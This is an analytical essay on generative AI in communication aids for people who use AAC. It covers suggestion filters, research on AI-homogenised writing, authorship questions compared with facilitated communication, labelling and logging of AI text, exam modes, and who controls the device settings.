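Trying the keywords before typing the sentence adds four minutes for an average one-switch user and about half a minute for someone who types 10 words per minute. Neither figure includes time spent reading the unsuitable suggestions. A short notice that the model won't write about this subject would at least stop the user from trying again with different keywords.

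A hard block is the worst option for both messages. It gives the software a veto over words the user has deliberately chosen, which no speaking person has to accept. It may also stop a victim from telling a nurse or police officer what happened.

A warning adds little delay, but it can be dangerous if other people can read the screen. A notice about violence could alert the carer before the user has spoken to anyone else. Users will probably also get into the habit of dismissing frequent warnings, so each one adds a selection without making them think again.

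Filtering only suggestions is the best of the three for people who can spell. For someone who relies on symbols, it may amount to a hard block, because they cannot type a sentence that the filter leaves out. They would need buttons for the relevant words that the filter does not control.

Softening a user's message can do more harm than openly refusing to write it, because the user may not notice the change. The model might turn "carer hit" into "I had a difficult night with my carer". A tired user could accept this as close enough, and a nurse might take it as a complaint about poor service. In a conversation with a friend, the model might turn an affectionate insult into "You're so cheeky!" This is harmless, but it doesn't sound like the user and may spoil the joke.

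A more precise rule would let the model use any word the user has typed, and filter only offensive words that the model introduces. The keywords "carer hit" would then produce the intended sentence with no extra selections. The rule works less well with initials, because the letters "hhm" don't show whether the user means "hit", so a strict filter would still hide it.

No published study appears to have tested content filters on AI suggestions with AAC users. The comparison above therefore relies on counting selections and reasoning about what could happen, and it cannot show how often real filters block or soften a message. Cerebral Palsy Alliance's *Exploring Taboo Language in AAC Systems* advertises two Flinders University surveys, one for adult AAC users in Australia and one for speech pathologists. The surveys cover taboo words in AAC systems generally, so they may show what users want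 but not how a filter performs.

### Reasons to filter some suggestions

Some filtering can protect the user's control. If a model suggests an insult the user never had in mind, one eye-tracking slip could make the device say it on their behalf, and anyone reading the screen would see it even if it wasn't selected. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) cites research showing that LLMs can reinforce negative stereotypes about disabled people. A disabled user has good reason not to want such stereotypes among the suggestions.

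But filtering mistakes can take much longer to deal with than unwanted suggestions. If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds, the switch user could have read and ignored 80 offensive ones in the four minutes they lost. The person who types 10 words per minute could have read and ignored about 10 in the time they lost. This comparison of time leaves out the harm of speaking a slur by accident and the much greater harm of failing to report an assault.

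Children need a different balance, but deleting words is a poor way to protect them. AbleNet's *Every Word Matters* advises adults to keep all the words on a device and schedule when a young user gets access to those that seem inappropriate. This is a manufacturer's advice rather than a tested method. It could also put children at risk if adults schedule words for body parts or abuse alongside swear words, since a young child may need to report abuse long before adults think they should have access to swear words.

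Public services that supply devices also have duties of care. In another abstract in the Communication Matters booklet, Rachel Clare discusses social media apps on the devices her NHS service provides. She worries about misinformation, data collection and tools that can create illegal sexual images of children, but she also wants to protect patients' freedom of speech and personal choice. She asks whether patients understand what they are agreeing to when they download an app.

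Clare's abstract does not discuss filters on AI suggestions, and her concerns only partly apply to them. A service has a strong case for blocking a tool that makes illegal images, but a much weaker one for stopping an adult from swearing at a friend, which is legal and common among speaking adults. The duty of care also counts against heavy filtering, because users are less safe if they cannot use their device to report an assault. Adults should therefore be able to choose whether offensive suggestions are filtered, and the device should speak whatever they type.

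### Evidence that suggestions make people write alike

Even without a filter, AI suggestions can make people's writing more alike. Agarwal and colleagues asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about their favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

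The suggestions raised the average similarity score between the Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54. They also made it harder for a computer program to tell which country a writer came from. For the emails, which contained few obvious cultural references, the program's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, not much better than guessing.

The suggestion lists show how ranking can pull users toward ordinary wording. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. For Indian participants, the first celebrity suggested was never the one they eventually wrote about. Better suggestions appeared after they typed more, which is easy on an ordinary keyboard but slow with a switch.

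There is less evidence that the suggestions changed people's choices. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 essays by Indian participants who used AI and in none of the 24 by those who did not. Christmas was about equally common in both groups. The change in style was clearer. People who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while the AI-assisted essays used more general phrases about family gatherings and happiness.

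*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found changes in people's opinions as well as their style. The study asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to an LLM. Among those who used it to generate much of their text, the share of essays that took no clear position was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. These heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. A communication-aid maker that asks only whether customers are happy with an AI feature could therefore miss this loss.

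Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access to the LLM at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People with weaker opinions may have relied on it more, which would explain some of the difference. Participants who used it mainly for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without AI. The researchers counted people as light users only if they reported generating less than 40% of their text with the LLM. Someone who types "carer hit" and accepts "My carer hit me last night" gets about 65% of the characters from the model, so almost everyone who uses keyword expansion would count as a heavy user.

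Even correcting a finished text can change its meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. A model told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

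Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The prompts included an expert's comments on each essay, which may have encouraged larger changes, but the models changed the emotional tone even more without those comments. General revisions increased both positive and negative language, so the models didn't simply make the essays milder.

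Neither study recruited AAC users, and both used written tasks rather than live conversation. A short spoken message also gives a model less to rewrite than an essay does. The findings indicate that AI suggestions are likely to affect how AAC users express themselves, but not by how much.

### What autistic adults say about their tools

For *Bridging the Social & Technical Divide in Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, Martin and Nagalakshmi (2024) interviewed 12 autistic adults in the United States about their AAC apps. Only two used AAC full time, and most of the others could sometimes speak. Seven looked for apps with a flexible vocabulary. Five said AAC should suit autistic adults better, and one described many apps as "infantilizing" because they seem designed for children or students.

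Four participants liked word suggestions or automatic completion. One complained that suggestions could be inappropriate for the social context. That complaint supports some filtering, but the requests for adult vocabulary are a reason to limit it. A fixed level of politeness would probably not meet both needs, because a word people use among friends may be inappropriate at work.

Personalisation could rank a user's own words higher, but six of the 12 participants said they would never want an app to save personal information automatically. Four were comfortable with features they could deliberately turn on and easily turn off. Another had switched off every prediction in their app and wished it had no such features. Doing without predictions may make little difference to someone like the participant who types 100 words per minute on a physical keyboard. A person using a single switch would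 also avoid the model's influence, but would have to select every letter.

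## Showing whose words they are

People who accept AI suggestions may later have to convince a nurse, a teacher or a bank that the words were their own. Griffiths and colleagues argue that in some cases doubts about this would be justified. They use casuistry, an ethical method that compares a new case with an older one that people have already judged. Their older case is facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person appears to point to letters.

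### The helper and the language model

Facilitated communication attracted wide interest in the 1980s and 1990s because it seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in people with severe disabilities. Courts and police acted on messages produced with it. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes a girl with cerebral palsy who won a court's permission to leave her institution, and several allegations of sexual abuse in the United States. Lance McLemore, an AAC user who criticises the technique in the Communication Matters booklet, notes that some criminal accusations later proved false.

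Researchers can test who is writing in facilitated communication by giving the disabled person and the helper different information. If the disabled person sees a picture of a key and the helper sees a cup, a message reading "cup" came from the helper. In blinded tests, the messages overwhelmingly came from the helpers, who may not have realised this. ISAAC, the international society for AAC, commissioned a systematic review of this evidence, *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014). It then rejected facilitated communication both as a form of AAC and as a way "to communicate important life decisions". ISAAC's board passed the statement by a large majority, although Communication Matters' *FC and AAC* (2019) records that the UK chapter and one other abstained.

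Griffiths and colleagues argue that an LLM can take the helper's role when someone other than the user, or the device itself, supplies the prompt. They used ChatGPT to simulate two ways this could happen. In one, a chat about rain and a pub crawl, the partner's words were the only input. ChatGPT wrote that the Friday plans were exciting and that the pub crawl "sounds like a great time", so a user who hated pubs would have seemed keen to go.

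For the second demonstration, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman who lived in Mansfield and liked Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City football club. Each time they typed "next", it produced another remark for her to make, so a user working this way would choose only when to speak. Such a profile might be accurate, but a relative or carer could also write it from their own assumptions. ChatGPT then added opinions that weren't in the profile. It had her say that she was "a huge fan" of Marvel, that Mansfield was "a pretty cool place to live" and that the football team had been "on fire lately".

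In both cases the partner hears a fluent sentence and takes it as the user's. Griffiths and colleagues describe the worst outcome as "communication with someone else's content". They don't claim that every device with an LLM works like this, but they want designers to ask who formed the intention behind a message as well as who worded it.

### How far the comparison goes

Griffiths and colleagues accept that it matters whether the user understands a message and consciously chooses it. Someone who types "iwtgh", reads five sentences and picks "I want to go home" has done both. Making the final selection doesn't prove either, because someone who can't read the options may touch one at random.

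A helper who moves someone's hand interferes with their selections, so the typed text doesn't show what the person would have chosen alone. An LLM usually generates text after the user has selected something, so software can store the user's input separately from the model's output. This makes authorship easier for an outsider to check, provided nobody else is operating the device.

That an LLM never touches the user is a weaker defence. AAIDD's *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, a statement by an American disability association, raises similar doubts about a technique in which a helper prompts the person to point to letters. A helper can influence a message without holding the person's hand, and so can an LLM's list of suggestions.

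Another objection is that nobody is the sole author of a conversation. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a child telling a story about a photograph with a speech therapist. The therapist asks how the child felt, who the story is about and who else is in the picture. The child uses a device to answer "nervous", "me" and "Mom". The therapist has shaped the story, but both of them can see who contributed what. When an LLM fills in the same story, its additions come out in the same synthetic voice as the child's words, so the partner can't tell them apart. This is a reason to make the AI's part clear, but not a reason to avoid using AI.

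AI might even reduce other people's influence on what a user says. In a conference session listing, Closing The Gap (2025) points out that school aides and parents often shape what AAC users produce, and proposes AI writing support so that students can do more of the writing themselves. The listing includes no results, but it is fair to compare AI with human help, since a user who chooses among AI suggestions may have more say than one whose aide guesses the rest of the sentence.

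A user's style can't prove who wrote a message. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) found the linguistic habits of both user and helper in facilitated messages. This challenges the view that the helper is always the only author, but the analysis can't show who supplied the content of any particular sentence. Style is even less reliable as evidence with AI, because a personalised model can imitate it.

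Griffiths's later work allows more for differences between users and occasions. *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships* (Pease and Griffiths, 2026) places AI-assisted communication aids on a spectrum of authorship and agency, and suggests that the right balance between user and model may depend on the purpose of the conversation. A joke at a party and a statement to the police could then require different amounts of proof that the words are the user's own.

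### Suspicion that users already face

Zisk and Niemeijer distinguish real inauthenticity, where the AI changes what someone means, from "presumptions of inauthenticity", where people wrongly assume that AAC users aren't the source of their own messages. AI errors do more damage to people who already face this assumption. Zisk and Niemeijer also cite an article in the *ASHA Leader*, a magazine for American speech and hearing professionals, in which Holyfield and Williams (2025) raise the problem of undue judgement about authorship. Williams uses AAC himself.

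A label such as "written with AI" could give a sceptical conversation partner another reason to ignore the user. A doctor who already talks to the carer instead of the patient may take it as permission to continue. If the user then has to prove that they meant what they said, the safeguard has added to their work.

Gavin Clifton questions the idea that slower writing is more authentic. In *When the Conversation Doesn’t Wait*, published by Communication Matters, he says the person who built every sentence letter by letter while the banter moved on "wasn't the authentic me". He recently started using Smartbox's Smart Prompt and likes turning a few keywords into relaxed banter. But he also co-leads a songwriting group that works slowly and uses no generative AI to compose. He wants to decide for himself when to use each approach. He says the debate about AI and disabled people's identity is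 usually led by people who have never been left behind by a conversation.

Research on people who don't use AAC supports the worry about suspected AI use. *Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of crisis counselling, cites earlier findings that people rate messages lower when they suspect AI wrote them, whether or not the suspicion is correct. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), one respondent wanted to disclose AI use to avoid taking too much credit, while another feared that people would discount their contribution. Disclosure might harm AAC users more, because people already doubt their authorship, but neither study measured this.

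Four AAC users who took part in a workshop on professional guidance, described in the Communication Matters booklet, listed transparency, inclusion and control among their priorities. A user can want a clear account of what the AI does without wanting a warning attached to every sentence.

### Labelling AI text

A label could be a mark on the partner's screen, a short sound or a spoken notice. Designers first have to decide which messages need one. Moulam reads the EU's AI Act as requiring AI-generated content to be identifiable, but nearly every modern aid uses some prediction. Designers could label a message if the model supplied more than a set share of the characters.

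| What the user does | What the device says | Characters from the model | Who settled the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "iwtgh" and picks the right sentence | "I want to go home" | 71% | The user |
| Chooses between a generated "yes" and "no" | "No" | 100% | The user |
| Types "I can do that" and misses a wrong correction | "I can't do that" | 13% | The model |
| Presses "next" | A remark about Manchester City | 100% | The model, and whoever wrote the profile |

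A threshold of 50% would label the first two messages, which express exactly what the user meant, and miss the third, which says the opposite. A better rule would distinguish between text the user typed, text the model expanded from the user's words and text the model produced without any words from the user. It would catch the wrong correction only if the software also marked changes to finished text.

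Spoken labels would be tiresome. At 150 words per minute, "I want to go home" takes 2 seconds to say, and "I wrote this message with AI" takes 2.4 seconds, so the label would last longer than the message. A partner who heard it all day would soon stop listening. A small mark on a screen is less intrusive, but it doesn't help a partner who can't see the screen, such as someone on the phone.

Labels are most useful for suggestions that the user hasn't accepted. People reading Weinberg's screen sometimes mistook the model's faint text for his own words. Marking those suggestions clearly, or leaving them off a partner's screen, would keep him from getting credit or blame for something he never said. Neither would require him to make extra selections.

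Telling partners in advance avoids repeated labels. A user could store "I use AI to help me write, but I choose what I say" and play it when meeting someone new. The statement takes about 5 seconds to speak, plus about 18 seconds for an average one-switch user if finding and playing it takes two selections. It doesn't identify which words came from the model, and it would mislead partners if the user often let the device reply automatically.

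The crisis-counselling study offers some support for this approach. Counsellors who acknowledged clients' suspicions and reassured them had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided the subject. But good counsellors may also be more likely to offer reassurance, so the reassurance itself may not have caused the better outcomes. AAC users should still be free to skip the explanation, for instance when they need a stranger's help in an emergency.

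### Keeping a record of how a message came about

A log can provide evidence of authorship without interrupting a conversation. The software would record what the user typed, the model's suggestions and the device's final speech output. Each part of the record addresses a different doubt about who chose the words and reveals something different about the user.

| Entry in the log | What it helps to show | What it may reveal |
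|---|---|---|
| Letters, keywords and selections | How much the user specified | Spelling mistakes and abandoned drafts |
| All the candidates | Whether the user had a real choice | Private or embarrassing suggestions they rejected |
| Edits and time before selecting | Whether the user had time to read | Fatigue or difficulty reading |
| The preceding conversation | Whether the model repeated the partner's ideas | The partner's private remarks |
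| Profile, instructions and model version | Who set up the AI, and whether it has changed | Personal facts in the profile |

None of these entries proves that the user understood the message. Someone may look at a list for 15 seconds without being able to read it. A short selection time is also poor evidence of carelessness, because a user may recognise a familiar sentence at once.

The user should normally be the only person who can see the log. A speech therapist might need a few entries to investigate repeated errors, and a court might need the history of one disputed statement, but neither has a reason to read months of conversations. Access by family members and carers is a particular problem because the user may have written about them. A complete log would also show what the user nearly said, which people who speak can keep to themselves.

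A sceptic may not trust a log that the user can change, but a log that the user can't change or delete becomes a form of surveillance. A designer could reduce this conflict with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from each entry plus some random data. An outside service would store only the code. The user could later reveal one entry with its random data, and anyone could check that they matched the stored code. The user could keep the rest of the log private or delete it. A match would show that nobody had altered the entry, but not what the user meant by it.

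Makers should keep a different kind of record. Moulam wants them to track when an AI algorithm changes a data set and keep an audit trail explaining the change, so that it doesn't disadvantage AAC users. Makers could also record model versions and default instructions, which contain no private conversations. Such a record could show that a new version began adding opinions or altering negatives, and the maker would then be responsible for explaining the change.

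### Checking authorship directly

The method that discredited facilitated communication can also test an AI system. A tester shows the user one of four pictures, which neither the partner nor the model can see, and the user names it through the device. The tester does this eight times, choosing the picture at random each time. Someone guessing would get at least six right only about 0.4% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that the information came from the user.

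A person typing at 10 words per minute takes about a minute to spell and speak eight five-letter words. An average one-switch user would need more than seven minutes, not counting breaks. Users may do badly on the test because they are tired, have trouble seeing the pictures or dislike being tested. Doing well shows that they can convey simple information through the system, but doesn't prove that they wrote every later message.

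The harm to dignity is greater than the loss of seven minutes. Speaking people don't have to name pictures before a bank accepts their instructions. Routine tests would treat every AAC user as a suspect, including those who type independently and read every suggestion. But dignity alone isn't enough reason to rule out all checks. Practitioners of the rapid prompting method have also called authorship tests stigmatising, and refusing the tests leaves the person at risk of someone else speaking in their name.

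Tests are best limited to cases where there is a specific reason to doubt who is in control and a mistake could do serious harm. The user should agree to the test and know who will see the result. Where possible, the test should examine the model or the helper, not the user's general competence. For example, software could rerun a logged conversation with the user's keywords removed. If the model offers the same reply every time, the keywords probably made little difference, though the user might still have chosen that reply because they agreed with it.

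### Making decisions with yes or silence

Dan Stanton, a 38-year-old man with cerebral palsy, has very little movement and usually answers his personal assistants with yes or no. He co-wrote a conference abstract (Communication Matters booklet, p. 25), which stresses that he is physically disabled and not learning disabled. When his only signal was an inconsistent eyebrow raise, banks and other institutions questioned his capacity and asked for formal authority and proof.

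His assistants developed a system with two stages. First, different people independently ask him about decisions and feelings, on different days, using five-point scales on paper. Then software presents a series of options, some generated by AI, and he answers each with yes or silence. An audit trail records every step. The system is meant to let an AI, or a person who doesn't know him, identify a problem and what he wants done about it.

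Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so ten answers can distinguish up to 1,024 outcomes. That is enough for a complicated decision, but AI or other people have written the options. Silence is also hard to interpret, because it may mean no, or that Stanton was tired, didn't hear the question or moved his eyebrow too slightly for anyone to notice.

Small errors add up along a path like this. If his assistants interpreted each answer correctly 95% of the time, an invented figure, they would get all ten right only 60% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 93%, but he would have to answer 30 questions. The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated. Someone who is exhausted may miss the same question three times in a row, so asking on different days, as with the paper forms, is a valuable safeguard.

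According to the abstract, the audit trail documents the person's reasoning, but it can show only which options Stanton had and how others recorded his answers. If he says yes to changing banks, the record doesn't show why unless he also chose a reason, and AI may have suggested that reason too. Every list therefore needs a "none of these" option, and important questions need to be repeated with the options in a different order.

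Unlike facilitated communication, the tool depends on Stanton's own movement. But someone still has to interpret a faint signal, and the answer they expect may influence what they see. A second observer who can't hear the question could record whether Stanton's eyebrow moved. This would apply blinding to the observer without making Stanton take an extra test of his abilities. The abstract reports no trial of the system's accuracy.

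A bank would need to see Stanton's decision, the questions that led to it and how the assistants checked his answers, but not his feelings forms or the history of unrelated choices. Even this much evidence intrudes on his privacy in a way that most customers avoid. But without it, an institution would probably refuse his instructions or someone else would decide for him, so a limited record may give him more control than complete privacy would.

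### Switching off the AI for an exam

In another conference abstract (Communication Matters booklet, p. 49), Slaughter, Griffiths and Murphy-Mann propose that makers could give AAC software an "exam mode" that blocks external tools, internet searches and generative AI. They planned a workshop to ask AAC users and others about barriers and solutions, so the proposal is early and untested.

Exam mode addresses the problem of a model supplying a student's answers. In a geography exam, a student might type "tcoaic" and receive "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The model supplied all but the first letter of the answer, so an examiner couldn't tell whether the student knew the capital or only recognised it. Blocking internet searches wouldn't help, because the model may already contain the answer.

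Without the AI, the student may need much longer. At the speeds the first man with ALS reached in SpeakFaster's scripted dialogues, a 300-word answer would take 74 minutes without the system and 46 with it. The real difference might be smaller, because the system would probably work less well on essay sentences than on short dialogues. Extra time can make up for slow typing but can't prevent fatigue.

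Turning off ordinary word prediction as well could slow users down much more. For the switch users whose device settings researchers revised, writing 300 words would take 110 minutes with prediction and 199 without it. Exam mode should therefore leave word prediction on unless the exam tests spelling. Some newer word predictors also use LLMs, so a rule that bans "AI" could remove this help by accident.

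*Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users* argues that AI writing support is a form of access for students who use AAC, not cheating. If other students can use ChatGPT to plan and revise, AAC users should have similar tools in their devices. This argument is strong for coursework where everyone may use AI. In an exam that bans AI for everyone, a student who uses AAC has a claim to help with producing words, but not with the knowledge or skill being tested. For example, a science exam might allow grammar correction that an English exam would forbid.

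A record that exam mode stayed on would protect the student from later accusations. The examiner would need the start and finish times and a list of active features, with no access to the student's everyday messages. The student must also be able to speak to the invigilator throughout. Even when the software locks everything else outside the exam paper, it should leave stored phrases such as "I feel sick" or "I need the toilet" available, so that students who rely on them don't have to spell them out.

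## Who controls the settings, and people still learning language

Exam mode would switch off a student's AI for a few hours. For the rest of the day, someone has to decide whether the AI is on, how much it may write and what happens after an update. Users who can't access those settings can't change a safeguard that gets in their way, so they depend on a parent, a therapist or the manufacturer to choose well. Children, and adults who need help with decisions, often have the least say in these choices.

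Moulam's August 2026 list of ways AI could put AAC users at a disadvantage includes several failures that have little to do with how well the AI writes. A user may misunderstand the button that turns AI on, or override their choice by accident. The maker may switch to a different language model, or fail to notice that the existing one is getting worse. An AI voice may require a subscription or an internet connection. Moulam presents these as risks and gives no figures for how often they occur.

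### Turning the AI on and off

PRC-Saltillo and Smartbox both leave their generative features off until someone turns them on. This prevents surprises, but people who would benefit from the features may never find them. A user who can reach the menu loses little time. By the steps in PRC-Saltillo's online manual, *AI Features*, turning the AI off again takes at least six selections, or about 55 seconds for an average one-switch user. That delay is acceptable once a month but far too slow during a conversation.

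The same apps have a quicker way to undo a correction to a single message. After the AI corrects a text, its button becomes an undo button, and selecting it once restores the original wording. Each feature also has its own switch, so someone can keep the spelling correction and turn off the feature that remembers past messages.

Moulam argues that neither a simple opt-in button nor an age checkbox is enough. Smart Prompt, Smartbox's tool for writing custom AI instructions, goes somewhat further. According to Zyteq's *Create AI-powered tools with Smart Prompt*, it shows a notice about age and consent that the user can operate with their own access method. But the notice appears only when someone turns the online AI tools on, or off and on again, so the user may never see it if a therapist sets up the device before handing it over.

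A better consent step would show the user what they are agreeing to. The device could take a message they have just written, display the AI's version beside it and let them choose. This takes a few more selections than a tick box, but only once, and it doesn't require the user to understand the word "AI".

### Choosing the level of help

A person may want jokes and whole sentences with friends, but only word prediction with a doctor. Changing five or six settings each time would be impractical with a slow access method. A designer could instead offer a few presets, such as "my words only", "finish my words" and "write sentences", each with a button on the main screen, so that changing level would take one selection. The device could remove even that step by switching automatically by location. However, this would require tracking the user, and the device might choose wrongly when a friend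 visits the user in hospital.

People also forget which preset is on. Smart Prompt avoids this by giving each kind of help its own button. According to Bridges Canada's *Smart Prompt*, the tool acts on a message after the user has typed it, so they can decide each time whether to use it. But extra buttons can slow down switch scanning. If the device highlights one row at a time, a new row at the top of the screen adds a step to every selection below it. Putting the AI row at the bottom avoids this delay.

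### Updates that nobody announces

An update can make a model worse for one person even if most customers think it has improved. Suppose a one-switch user composes 1,000 characters a day, and an update reduces their keystroke savings from 65% to 60%. They would need 400 selections instead of 350, which adds nearly eight minutes a day. These figures are invented, but a change of this size would be easy to miss. The user might only feel more tired, and the family might attribute that to the user's health.

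An update notice should therefore say which model changed, what it now does differently and how to go back. With the user's permission, the device could also test the new model on phrases they often use and list any that need more selections than before. The option to go back is the most valuable part, because without it a user who finds the new model worse is stuck with it. As with AI voices, it is also the most expensive part for the maker.

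Zisk and Niemeijer observe that companies have introduced AI features without clearly telling customers or giving them a clear way to opt out. Makers' public commitments don't always address these problems. Tobii Dynavox, which makes eye-gaze devices, commits itself to reliability and predictability in *Our approach to responsible AI* (2026), but the document does not mention default settings, off switches or notice of model changes.

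The layout needs protection too. Many AAC users learn the movement for each word, much as a typist learns where the keys are, so they can select it without searching. Zisk and Niemeijer warn that an AI that edits a page of vocabulary will disrupt these movements just as a person editing it would, but possibly without anyone knowing. A user who suddenly starts choosing wrong words may look confused or less able. A safer design puts AI suggestions in a fixed area and never moves the other buttons without permission. According to Zyteq's *Text Talker AI beta Grid set*, Smartbox has kept the Text Talker layout available without the AI toolbar, so people who know it well don't have to relearn anything.

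### Speech that always works

Smart Prompt needs an internet connection because it sends the user's text and the instruction to OpenAI. If the connection fails, the user can still speak by typing the whole sentence, but they can lose time first waiting for a reply that never comes. A symbol showing that the device is offline would let them type the whole sentence from the start.

Losing the voice is much worse. Moulam asks of AI voices that work only online or with a subscription, "What can be more harmful than being silenced?" A device can guard against this by storing a basic voice locally and switching to it automatically when the AI voice is unavailable. The user might dislike the sound, and a partner on the phone might not recognise them, but the message would get through with no extra selections. Typing, stored phrases and the basic voice should also keep working after a subscription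 ends.

Even a device that works fully offline depends on somebody charging it. Esme Lewis-Tubb, a young AAC user whose abstract appears on page 62 of the Communication Matters booklet, asks school staff to look at her, wait for her to finish and help get her device ready. If an adult forgets to charge it, she loses control of it just as completely as if they had locked the settings.

### Who writes the instructions

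On page 38 of the same booklet, Will Wade and Becky Fry present Smart Prompt as a way for AAC users, clinicians, educators and communication partners to make AI tools without programming. To make one, they open the page in edit mode, add a button and write an instruction, such as "make this more casual". They then choose whether the AI's answers appear in separate cells or go straight into the user's writing area. The tool has no memory of earlier answers and performs one task at a time.

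Users who can write the instruction have unusually direct control. They could tell the model to keep their swearing, use Scottish words or never add an exclamation mark. Waller's objection to speaking with someone else's text is somewhat weaker if the user has set the rules for that text.

Someone other than the user can also write the instruction. Suppose a teacher creates a button with the instruction "turn these words into a polite, positive sentence". A student types "home now" and gets "I'd love to go home when you have a moment". The student pressed the button and approved the sentence, but the teacher had already decided that the student would not sound impatient. Unless the button shows its instruction, the student may not know why every sentence comes out polite and positive.

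If the AI's answers appear in separate cells, the user's own words stay unchanged until they select an alternative. Putting an answer directly in the writing area saves a selection, but the user has to notice what changed. If users could see each button's instruction on request and turn off any button, they would still have most of the convenience of somebody else setting up the buttons.

Many users will need that help. In *Using the Expand tool with Trinity Joy*, Del Monte reports that she added the AI tools to Trinity Joy's device herself and came back later to see how they worked. Some people would never get the tools without a clinician willing to do this, though the same access would also let a clinician remove them.

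### How other people can overrule the user

| Who holds the controls | What they know best | How they can overrule the user | What could limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | What they mean, and how much help they want today | A setting they chose months ago still shapes their messages | Occasional reminders, and a quick way to change it |
| Family or carers | The user's history, routines and signals | They change settings, write the instructions, refuse consent or put the device away | Controls that the user can always reach, and someone outside the family to ask |
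| Clinician or teacher | Language development and access methods | They add or remove tools, choose the vocabulary or restrict the settings menu | A trial period that the user agrees to, with a date to review it |
| Manufacturer | How the software works | It changes the model, layout, defaults or price for every customer at once | Advance notice, a way back and basic speech that never expires |

The manufacturer's choices affect the most users. Even a default that users are allowed to change affects those who don't know about the setting or can't get to the menu. Grid, for example, hides symbols marked as adult until someone changes a setting, as Bridges Canada's *New Updates in Grid* explains. Makers can reduce this problem by involving users earlier. Wade and the AAC user Paul Pickford describe how Smartbox asks users what matters to them before it builds an AI feature, then tests prototypes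 with them. But the few people who help with a prototype can't choose the right default for everyone.

Companies that supply the AI model also control who can use it. OpenAI's rules bar anyone under 13 from using Smart Prompt and require adult consent for anyone under 18, whatever the family or therapist thinks. Age is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of whether someone understands the tool. The rules require consent for a 17-year-old who reads well but not for an 18-year-old who can't read the suggestions.

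Explanations of an AI's behaviour may go to someone other than the person who uses it. Global Symbols describes discussions in 2026 about giving practitioners logs, configuration options and ways to understand why a tool behaved as it did. These would help a therapist fix problems, but a user who has only an on-off switch would still need the therapist to find out what went wrong.

### Children, and adults who need help deciding

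Parents usually control what young children do online, and there are good reasons to let them decide whether a device sends a seven-year-old's words to a company. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), researchers showed 24 parents examples of children talking to chatbots. The parents wanted to see and moderate individual conversations, with controls that adapted to the child's age.

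The same control would be much more intrusive on a communication aid, because the log of a speech-generating device may show a parent nearly everything a child says, while a speaking child's chatbot history shows only a small part. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, lists cases where adult involvement could discourage children from disclosing bullying or seeking help, and where adults could override disabled children's communication choices.

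One way to divide control is to let adults decide whether and when a young child can use sentence generation, while the child always keeps the buttons that undo the AI's changes, turn off its suggestions and speak exactly what they have selected. Adults would still influence how the child communicates, but they couldn't make the AI speak for the child or block the child's own words. The child should gain control of the remaining settings as they learn to read and understand the tool.

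Adults with intellectual disabilities also lose control when other people assume they can't decide. An abstract on page 36 of the Communication Matters booklet describes interviews with eight people with Rett syndrome, a rare genetic condition that severely limits speech and movement, and 13 of their communication partners. With tailored support such as eye-gaze devices and structured choices, the people with Rett syndrome expressed meaningful preferences about their daily lives. The findings are preliminary and come from a small group, but they are a reason to try asking the user before handing every setting to a carer.

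A concrete trial is easier to understand than a question about AI. A supporter could let the person send some messages with the AI and some without, ask which way they preferred, and repeat this on different days. The device could also count how often the person presses undo. Frequent use probably means the AI's suggestions are wrong or unwelcome. Rare use is harder to interpret, since the person may be satisfied, may not notice the changes or may find the button hard to reach.

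Care staff make many such decisions informally. Katie Dooley Cawley and colleagues (page 56 of the booklet) interviewed 16 paid staff in English adult social care, who sometimes simplified or temporarily reduced a person's AAC to protect that person's wellbeing. The researchers see this as skilled judgement rather than neglect. That may often be right, but they did not interview the people whose communication changed. If staff reduce the AI's help in the same way, they should record why they reduced it and when they will restore it.

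### Checking a sentence takes literacy

A user who can't read a suggestion well can't use the controls that depend on reading it. Zisk and Niemeijer compare LLMs with calculators. People need some mathematics to notice that a calculator's answer is absurd, but they miss the practice that teaches it when they use the calculator. Similarly, a person needs vocabulary, grammar and editing skills to check an AI's sentence, but gets little practice in any of them when the AI writes it.

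Suppose a child selects "dog" and "bite". The AI might offer "The dog bit me", "The dog might bite me" and "I want the dog to bite". An adult who reads well can tell these apart, but a child who recognises only the word "dog" may choose the top one whatever they meant, and somebody may then think the dog has bitten them.

Symbols give users limited help in choosing between suggestions. Smart Prompt can add a symbol to each suggestion, but Zyteq explains that each cell contains only one, and that the full sentence appears in symbols only after the user selects it. All three sentences about the dog could therefore have the same picture. The child would have to choose one to find out what it says, but could still check the symbols in the writing area before speaking. Zyteq advises anyone giving the tool to symbol users to ask whether the user can understand the suggestions and knows that the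 AI makes mistakes and is optional.

The device could also read the suggestions aloud. At 150 words per minute, the three sentences about the dog take about six seconds, which is quick compared with switch scanning. However, the child has to remember all three and understand how "might" changes the meaning. People nearby may also hear the suggestions and mistake one for the child's answer.

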